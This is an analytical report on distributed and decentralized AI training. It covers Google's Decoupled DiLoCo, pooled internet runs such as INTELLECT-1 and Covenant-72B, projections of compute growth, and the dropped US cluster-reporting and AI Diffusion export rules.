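| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Data parallelism that can drop failed chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups |
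|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The fairer comparison is with 58 percent, because Google's Gemini team had already described a way to continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The gain is still large. Eight groups totaling 1.2 million chips do as well as a single group of 150,000, because a failure affects only one group.

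The announcement also says that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, while data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s. These figures, too, come from a simulation, in which a model with 5 billion parameters trains across eight data centers and each step takes one second. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit compression. With 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s.

In real training runs, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.1 percent on benchmarks on average, compared with 64.4 percent for data parallelism. The paper's most extensive test used a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. With Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups and the failures expected among 1.2 million chips, the model scored 69.8 percent on text and 58.6 percent on images. With data parallelism and no failures, it scored 70.1 percent and 58.7 percent.

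With 16 groups, a smaller model scored 33.6 percent on image tests, compared with 38.2 percent for data parallelism. The researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce this gap. Their experiments were small by the standards of leading developers. The trillion-token run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

### One model in four regions

Google also tested the method over real distances by training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in the American Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. The links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard says is achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. Training was about as fast as when all eight groups were in one data center.

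According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the researchers had not tried to reserve extra bandwidth, which a developer planning a large conventional run would do. The test is good evidence that distant sites can train a model together over modest links, but it provides little evidence about how the method compares with data parallelism over a fast, dedicated network.

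Nvidia tested training over a better connection, dividing 3,072 chips between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart to train the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed reached with all the chips in one place. The model was much larger than Google's, but the test used only two sites and few chips.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that would add little to a conventional run. The researchers combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, which left the slowest groups 18 percent behind the fastest. The run still matched the quality of one in which all groups waited for one another. In another test, four groups trained throughout and up to twelve more joined at intervals, to simulate using chips that are idle at night. The added groups shortened training by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent under data parallelism.

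An operator could use these methods to add old or temporarily idle chips at any of its sites to a training run. A count of the chips in its newest data center would not include those chips.

### Leading models and linked campuses

Some leading developers were already training across several sites before Google published Decoupled DiLoCo. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5, and Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, said Google had trained Gemini at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each.

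*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) argued that construction times, permits and power supply were pushing single-site training to its limits. Single sites have since grown much larger than the paper suggested they would, and OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra at a single site. Developers have therefore added multi-site training to their options without giving up large single sites.

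It is unclear how much companies that train across several data centers rely on DiLoCo itself. Google tested the decoupled version on its Gemma 4 models, which are smaller than its leading Gemini models, and describes it as part of its ongoing infrastructure research. A company with dedicated fiber like that between Microsoft's Fairwater campuses may be able to exchange updates much more often and so avoid some of the loss that Charles and colleagues measured.

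### How large a linked run could be

Microsoft, Google and other large companies are building connected data centers that each draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI points out that a company unable to get 10 GW in one place could split a training run across ten such sites. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing speed to power, the ten sites together would hold about 12 million H100e, roughly the low estimate for all AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

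The table compares 90-day runs at 30 percent of 8-bit peak speed. The last column assumes one copy of the model per site and the same 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in copies:

| Chips used | H100e | Total FLOP | FLOP of an equally good single-site run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Ten 1 GW sites | 12 million | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

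The ten sites could do the equivalent of a training run about five times as large as one on Colossus 2. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $380 billion, so money and chip supply would probably limit such a run more than bandwidth between the sites.

A run this large would also exceed an engineering limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, with the chips and methods of the time, a three-month run could not use its hardware efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. As a developer adds chips to a run of fixed length, each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation and spends more of its time moving data. The largest runs of 2026 are probably about a twentieth of the limit, and Colossus 2 could reach about a third of it in 90 days.

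Developers could exceed this limit by accepting lower efficiency, but there is a harder limit further on. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and trains on 20*N* tokens in batches of *B* tokens. It then needs 20*N* ÷ *B* steps. In each step, the calculation passes through every layer forward and backward, with two exchanges between chips per layer each way. All these delays have to fit into the training time:

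(20*N* ÷ *B*) × 4 × layers × delay per exchange ≤ training time

The largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train, assuming batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and three months of training. More chips would not raise this limit, because the steps have to happen one after another.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size, since larger batches mean fewer steps. Epoch AI calculates that efficiency would start to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if developers could enlarge batches as fast as one 2024 study suggested. DiLoCo may also allow larger batches. The trends Charles and colleagues found imply that the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times as large with two DiLoCo copies as with data parallelism, and more than four times as large with four. If this also holds for much larger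 models, the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP figure is too low for runs that use DiLoCo.

### From the largest site to the largest run

For a company with little compute outside its main site, such as SpaceXAI, the size of that site is still a reasonable guide to the largest training run it could do, though a run that large would need the whole site.

The guide fails for a company with many medium-sized sites. Judged by its largest tracked site, which has about 210,000 H100e, Google would be well behind its rivals, but its eleven tracked sites together had just under a million at the end of 2025. If Google had linked them all, with one copy of the model at each and a 1.6-fold loss of efficiency, they could have done the work of about 600,000 H100e in one place. That is almost three times the capacity of its largest site and more than that of New Carlisle, then the largest site in the world.

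A better estimate of a company's largest possible run therefore starts with the total compute at all the sites it can connect and subtracts the loss from training several copies of the model. The largest site sets a lower bound, and the company's total compute sets an upper bound. For Google DeepMind in December 2025, the upper bound was 7.5 times the lower. Satellite photographs can narrow the range by revealing more sites, but they can't show which sites a company has connected or how much compute it is willing to divert from customers and experiments.

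## INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and training over the public internet

Separate owners have trained language models with tens of billions of parameters by pooling their machines over the public internet. The largest of these runs used roughly a thousandth of the compute that leading companies put into a single model. Pooled runs once grew much faster than the companies' runs, but they seem not to have grown faster since late 2024.

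### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 42 days in October and November 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how 30 contributors supplied machines on three continents, with at most 112 H100s working at once. The model trained on a trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the compute:

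training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²²

Each machine had eight H100s and held a full copy of the model. The team used DiLoCo, so every copy trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, before the machines exchanged updates. The time for the exchange depended on how far apart they were:

| Location of the machines | Work | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
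|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 min | 1.7 min | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 38 min | 6.4 min | 86% |
| Three continents | 38 min | 7.8 min | 83% |

Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring them and looking for a faster route. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens in 2023, scored 35.1 percent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 percent with 13 billion.

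### Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect chose who could contribute to INTELLECT-1, but the start-up Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its training run. It coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

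Participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. The run had 6,190 rounds, which would take about 91 days without interruptions. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but each round used updates from no more than 20.

Because strangers could join, Covenant AI needed a way to reject bad updates. A program called Gauntlet tested whether a participant's update made the model better at predicting small samples of text. It also compared the improvement on data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data, which helped it catch participants who copied someone else's update. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9.

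The finished model performed about as well as two models that companies had trained in ordinary clusters:

| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

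The scores are percentages, and the FLOP figures again come from the rule of thumb. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here because Lidin and colleagues gave the models no worked examples. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final training phase on better data, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the best pooled model was more than two years behind the companies' models when it came out. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

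### Compressing the updates

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but a model of this size would still take too long to send over the internet in full. Covenant AI therefore used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes to the model into blocks, usually of 4,096 numbers, and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It sends each of these changes with 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block:

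full block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block = 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The compressed block is about 146 times smaller. INTELLECT-1's developers had sent each number with 8 bits instead of 32, which made each exchange only four times smaller.

Participants keep the changes they don't send and add 95 percent of them to the next round's changes. Suppose one parameter should change by 0.02 every round, which is too small to be among the 64 largest changes. The unsent change grows to 0.039 in the second round and 0.057 in the third, and eventually it is large enough for the participant to send.

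The method can reduce model quality because small changes arrive late and large ones are rounded. Epoch AI expects the loss to be modest. It points out that INTELLECT-1, which used milder compression, performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with similar compute around the same time. Lidin and colleagues say SparseLoCo does better than uncompressed DiLoCo. Their comparison of Covenant-72B with K2 and Llama 2 can't show whether compression reduces quality, because the three models were trained on different data.

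Covenant-72B also needed better connections than its paper suggests. After compression, each participant's update was about 16 gigabits. At the paper's upload limit of 110 megabits a second, sending one would take 145 seconds, about twice the 70 seconds reported for the whole exchange. Receiving 19 other updates in those 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits a second. The numbers fit much better if the paper's limits are in megabytes, which would make these connections over ten times as fast as a typical home upload.

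### Splitting a model among small machines

Compression doesn't help a participant whose machine has too little memory to hold the model. A 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training needs memory for other data as well. Nvidia's A100, an older data center chip, has 80 gigabytes at most.

The alternative is to give each machine only some of the model's layers. The first machine runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next machine. After the last layer, the machines pass corrections back in reverse order. These transfers have to happen for every batch, whereas DiLoCo can postpone an exchange for hundreds of steps.

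Macrocosmos, another company on the Bittensor network, tried this in mid-2026. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company divided a 100-billion-parameter model among 16 A100s in five American data centers, with three copies of each part. It compressed the activations 64-fold, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the machines' median upload speed of 856 megabits a second, the 15 transfers forward and 15 back would take about 39 seconds without compression and 0.6 seconds with it.

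The chips trained about 65 percent as fast as they would have in one data center. After every 100 minutes of training, they also stopped for 22 minutes to combine the three copies, so the overall speed was closer to half. Cruz calls the compression lossless, but the test covered only 1.1 billion tokens in two days, which is too little to show how good a fully trained model would be. At that rate, the 48 chips would need about five and a half years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

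Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its test used only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. Headlines about the "largest" decentralized run often refer to parameters. For example, Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* on a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines but gives no compute figure.

### Projects that need less coordination

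Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Many machines can generate attempts at problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group uses those attempts to update the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a run, open to anyone, on a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

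Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although the cause may have been the training recipe. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a conventional centralized setting.

A different approach produced Teutonic-I in August 2026. Over 70 days, participants downloaded the current best version of a model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission became the new starting point if it predicted text better by a clear enough margin, which happened 203 times. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average score of 62 percent on 11 tests, compared with 58 percent for Covenant-72B, although Teutonic-I has only 8.6 billion parameters. Nobody has reproduced these scores, and the developers don't say whether they checked the training data for test questions.

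Teutonic-I is hard to measure by the size of training runs because its compute is the sum of many separate runs by different people, who didn't have to use the same hardware or report how much they used.

### The growth rates and the gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies' runs. It put the gap at about 1,000-fold and calculated that the pools would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. The time depends on the ratio of the two growth rates:

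years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap corresponds to 5.0 years, and a gap of about 2,000-fold corresponds to 5.5 years. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the gap itself. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was about 830 to 8,300 times as large.

The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI derived its figure of 20-fold a year from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. At that rate, the increase would take 4.4 years. If it took five years, the average was only 14-fold a year.

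| Growth of decentralized runs | Gap of 1,000-fold | Gap of 2,000-fold | Gap of 8,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 14-fold a year | 6.7 years | 7.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 10-fold a year | 10 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 5-fold a year or less | never | never | never |

Recent growth belongs in the last row. Compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1, which finished training in November 2024, to Covenant-72B, whose paper appeared in March 2026. That is about 4.8-fold a year. No larger pooled run seems to have followed by early December 2026. If none has, growth over the two years averaged about 2.8-fold a year, and the gap has probably been widening. These rates are based on only a few runs, and one well-funded project could change them. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, promised a trillion-parameter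 model, according to TAO Daily, but there is no sign that anyone has completed it.

### The ceilings from Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI thinks that training the most advanced models over the internet is technically feasible. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that stronger compression would allow a model 8 times as large, which would take 64 times as much compute because larger models also need more data. Continuing to train during exchanges could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 3 percent of Grok 4's training compute. Going further would take methods that nobody has tested together at scale. Covenant-72B supports Epoch AI's optimism, because its compression was already stronger than these steps require.

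More participants also make training less efficient. If the compute needed kept rising 1.5-fold with every eightfold increase in copies of the model, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as an ordinary one. Researchers have not tested anywhere near that many copies.

Epoch AI doubts that the pools will gather enough chips this decade. To estimate how large they could become, it looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Bitcoin's computers and their buildings are worth about $30 billion, which Epoch AI says would pay for an AI site of roughly a gigawatt. The specialized Bitcoin machines can't train AI, but their value shows how much money a decentralized network has attracted.

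| Network | Speed in FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's participants | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²³ | 1.4 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| AI chips for the price of Bitcoin's network | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5,400 |

The first row is calculated from the amount of text that 20 participants processed per round. Epoch AI's speed for the same network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, appears to be about ten times too high. Epoch AI's conclusion that such networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast makes sense only with the lower figure.

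Epoch AI expects this room for expansion to allow three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold a year, however, the pools would reach the Folding@home level in a little over a year and the Bitcoin level in less than three. They would still be far behind the leading companies. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP after five years, about 600 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could do in 100 days. The pools could catch up only if the leading companies slowed down a lot or if a network attracted far more money than Bitcoin has.

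Supporters tend to use a more generous comparison, Bitcoin. Jaghouar and colleagues note that Bitcoin grew to over 10 GW in 12 years, and suggest that pooled AI training could exceed any centralized facility. But the figures behind Epoch AI's estimate imply that Bitcoin's hardware costs about $2 billion per gigawatt ($30 billion for about 14 GW), while an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. Matching Bitcoin's power consumption with AI chips would therefore cost over $500 billion.

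### Why idle chips are not one pool

The largest data center in late 2025 held only 2 to 4 percent of the AI compute in operation, and some chips sit idle for long periods. But the record of decentralized training gives several reasons to doubt that the rest of that compute could be combined into a much larger machine.

A few cloud companies own most of the chips, and they can rent idle ones to customers or use them for their own models. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep building their own data centers because these are more efficient. That realistically leaves a pool with the chips that smaller owners can't use or rent out more profitably.

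Someone also has to pay for the hardware. Cruz estimates that renting the eight B200s each Covenant-72B participant needed costs about $50 an hour. Running twenty such machines for 91 days would cost about $2.2 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2.3 billion at the same prices. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of investment in six decentralized AI start-ups by 2025. Paying in a network's own cryptocurrency attracts participants, but the currency can lose value quickly. Bittensor's fell 15 percent when Covenant AI announced in April 2026 that it was leaving the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

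Participants also come and go. Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because fewer people took part than it had planned. In an early progress report, Templar Research described participants falling out of sync with the others or sending their work at the wrong time.

Many of the remaining chips have too little memory to take part. A gaming computer, for example, can't hold a copy of Covenant-72B. Splitting the model across machines would let smaller ones contribute, but the Orion-100B test used data center chips with fast connections. Macrocosmos has trained a model on home computers, though not one with 100 billion parameters.

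An estimate of the installed stock is therefore a poor guide to the danger from decentralized training. The speed of existing networks is a better one, and Covenant-72B's network was about 1/3,700 as fast as Fairwater Atlanta.

### Detection, shutdown and the spread of power

Even a pool far behind the leading companies can be a problem for regulators. Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees how large it is. Low-communication methods make this easier because the parts seldom need to communicate. Providers could still look for suspicious traffic patterns, but they would have to share information with each other.

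Kryś and colleagues also expect dangerous models to become harder to shut down, because a network without a central operator could continue with new participants after others had left. The networks built so far are easier to stop. Covenant-72B depended on a program that selected updates, on one company's online storage and on payments through Bittensor, and INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B ran in a small number of data centers.

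The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks that compute thresholds will fail as decentralized training improves. That could happen well before pools catch up with the leading companies, because the pools grow while the threshold stays fixed. A pool as fast as Folding@home could do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level of the main EU threshold, in less than 50 days. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that compute. At 20-fold growth a year, a pooled run would reach the threshold in about a year, and at the recent rate of 2.8-fold a year, it would take about three years. A threshold based on total FLOP would still legally cover such a run, but the regulator would need to learn of it and find someone responsible.

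That argument is weaker against controls on the chips themselves. Low-communication methods reduce the need for fast networks between machines, but they don't reduce the number of chips a run needs, and usually increase it. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. They suggest that governments also consider the memory speed of chips and the networking equipment inside each machine, which pooled training still needs. Large companies can adopt any improvement the pools discover, so owning many chips should remain an advantage.

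Supporters of decentralized training see its resistance to control as a benefit. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that a few companies and governments are gaining control of advanced AI, which makes it easier to seize or misuse, and that pooling machines would let open projects compete. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) presents decentralized AI as a third competitor alongside the United States and China. Kryś and colleagues also see possible benefits, including training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines.

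Clark agrees that the technique could move power from a few companies to a larger federation, but only if it catches up with the leading developers. He notes that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while those developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. He can imagine models trained on pooled computing power becoming common on personal devices while the most capable models stay in the companies' data centers.

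Spreading the chips among many owners doesn't necessarily spread control. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of effectively running the network alone. Dare said Steeves had cut off Covenant AI's income, Unchained reported. If Dare is right, one person could stop paying the team behind the largest decentralized training run without owning any of its chips.

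## Two US rules dropped in 2025, on large clusters and on countries' chip totals

Under President Joe Biden, the US government tried both kinds of measure. An executive order in October 2023 required reports on single clusters above a certain speed, and an export rule in January 2025 limited how much computing power most countries could import in total. On one way of counting, the reporting threshold for a single cluster was nearly the same as the import limit for a whole country, about 50,000 H100s. President Donald Trump's administration dropped both rules within four months of taking office, so there is little evidence of how they would have worked. Their numbers can still be compared with what companies have built since.

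### The cluster definition of 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers had to report on models whose training exceeded a certain number of operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

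1. Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively".
3. It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

The order defines dozens of terms but not "datacenter," so it is unclear whether a campus with several buildings is one data center or several. Each of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips, so if each building counted as a separate data center, a large campus might have contained no reportable cluster.

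"Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link. Large clusters connect their machines through layers of switches, so a definition that required direct links would have covered almost none of them. The network condition also excluded buildings full of chips without the connections needed for a large training run.

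The third condition uses peak speed, which an owner can calculate from the number of chips. A cluster counted whether its owner used it for training, served customers with it or left it idle. But the order did not give a numerical precision, and the number of H100s needed to reach the line depends on it:

| Way of counting | Peak operations per second, one H100 | H100s at the line |
|---|---|---|
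| 16-bit numbers | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ | 25,300 |

Sparsity lets the chip skip some of the numbers in a calculation, which doubles its advertised speed. An owner of 60,000 H100s could have read the order as covering them or not, depending on whether they counted the doubled speed.

Running at 30 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, slightly more than the most plausible estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. No site had reached the threshold, about 100,000 H100e, when Biden signed the order. Colossus 1 was the first to do so, ten months later.

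### From one site to about thirty

Epoch AI's table of large sites makes it possible to count how many were above the line. The 16-bit and 8-bit readings of the order correspond to roughly 100,000 and 50,000 H100e:

| Size of site | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e or more | 1 | up to 34 |
| 50,000 H100e or more | 5 | up to 42 |

The figures for December 2026 are based on construction dates projected in June, which some owners have not met. For example, a campus in Cedar Rapids was due to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, but it is not on Epoch AI's current list of the five largest sites. But about 25 sites had already passed the higher line by mid-June, so most of the increase does not depend on projections.

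The 2024 count for the lower line is probably one too low, because Microsoft's Goodyear site first appears in the table in January 2025, with 58,000 H100e, but OpenAI had probably used it to train GPT-4.5 in 2024. All the counts also leave out sites that Epoch AI has not examined, and each site counts as one cluster.

Thirty sites is still a manageable number for a reporting rule, because about a dozen companies own them all. But the threshold no longer singles out the most powerful clusters. Colossus 2's computing speed, counted at 16 bits, is about 15 times the order's threshold. A regulator who wanted reports on only the few largest sites would have had to raise the threshold about 3.3-fold a year to keep up with the growth of the largest cluster. The order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

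### The proposal of September 2024

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule in September, in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal changed the definition of a cluster:

| Condition | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | None |
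| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | Over 10²⁰, without sparsity |
| Multiplying two numbers and adding a third | Not specified | Counts as two operations |

BIS gave no reason for removing the single-site condition or for the higher network speed. There is also some doubt about how much the removal changed, because the proposal's introduction uses the term "networking" but the text of the regulation uses "data center networking". A company could have argued that a fiber-optic cable between two campuses was not data center networking.

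The last two changes specified whether owners should count sparsity and how they should count operations, but not which numerical precision to use. The threshold could therefore still be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

The two definitions treat a run spread over several sites differently. The following examples use 16-bit speeds and assume that the network inside each site is fast enough unless stated otherwise:

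| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 120,000 H100s | Covered | Covered |
| The same site with internal links of 200 Gbit/s | Covered | Not covered |
| Two sites with 60,000 H100s each, joined at 400 Gbit/s | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The same two sites, joined at 5 Gbit/s | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two sites with 120,000 H100s each, joined at 5 Gbit/s | Covered as two clusters | Covered as two clusters |

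The proposal would thus have covered some linked sites that the order missed, but only if their connection was fast. Link speed is a poor guide to whether sites can train a model together. Google's four-region test used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, far below even the order's threshold. Google researchers published the first DiLoCo paper about ten months before BIS made its proposal.

Neither text specifies whether the network figure applies to each machine's connection or to the combined capacity between two groups of machines. If it applies to the combined capacity, a dedicated fiber route between two campuses could easily exceed 300 Gbit/s, and the proposal would have covered more of the largest companies' linked sites.

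The gap would have mattered little for those companies, because each of their main sites is above the line by itself. They would have had to tell BIS about every site, though not necessarily that the sites worked together. The gap mattered more for a developer with several sites just below the line. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each could together do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, and the developer would have had to report only under the order's separate threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations.

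The order had no such backstop for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report these customers' large training runs. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer's run across two sites with 60,000 H100s each would have failed the cluster test, so the cloud company would not have had to report it, however large it was. Adding the cluster test therefore made the threshold on total operations easier to avoid.

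### What the reports would have contained

Under the proposal, a company would have had to tell BIS every quarter about large clusters and training runs, including any it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. After its last large project, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

BIS listed four topics for its questions: training activities, ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety test results, and other risks. All four concern models, although BIS could have asked about other matters. A report from a cluster's owner would not necessarily have shown who was using the cluster. For example, when SpaceXAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the site's location and speed stayed the same.

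The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, all of them large technology companies, and that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. Covering some harmless clusters would therefore have done little damage, which is a reason to set a reporting threshold low.

BIS invited comments on how often companies should report, how to protect their information and where to set the thresholds, but it never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The closest US reporting requirements today are in California and New York state laws, which base their thresholds on training compute instead of cluster size.

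### Total processing performance

A week before Trump took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on January 15 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for friendly countries and small orders. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

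The rule measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, this is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

For an H100, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers give the same result:

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

TPP therefore avoids the problem of numerical precision that BIS left unsolved in its cluster definition. Like H100e, it doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

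BIS already used TPP to decide which individual chips needed a license. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30 percent of an H100's, is in the most tightly controlled class. The Diffusion Rule used this measure of chip quality to measure quantity too, by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a country or company.

### Limits for countries and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the world into three groups. Buyers based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally import chips without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. For Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, BIS kept its existing rules and would normally refuse a license. The quantity limits applied to everywhere else:

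| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed imports by ordinary buyers in one country, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same for a country that gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
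| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second equals 800 million TPP at 8-bit precision. In 2023, a company would have had to report a single cluster with that much computing power, which is slightly more than ordinary buyers in a whole country could import over three years under the 2025 rule.

Even so, a country could end up with more chips than the country figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips belonging to approved companies did not count toward it. A company could win approval by meeting strict security conditions, and several approved companies could each use their full allocation in the same country. Small orders didn't need a license, so they didn't count either. Thirty buyers, each importing the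 annual limit for license-free orders, could have brought in 51,000 H100s in a year, as many as the licensed total for three years.

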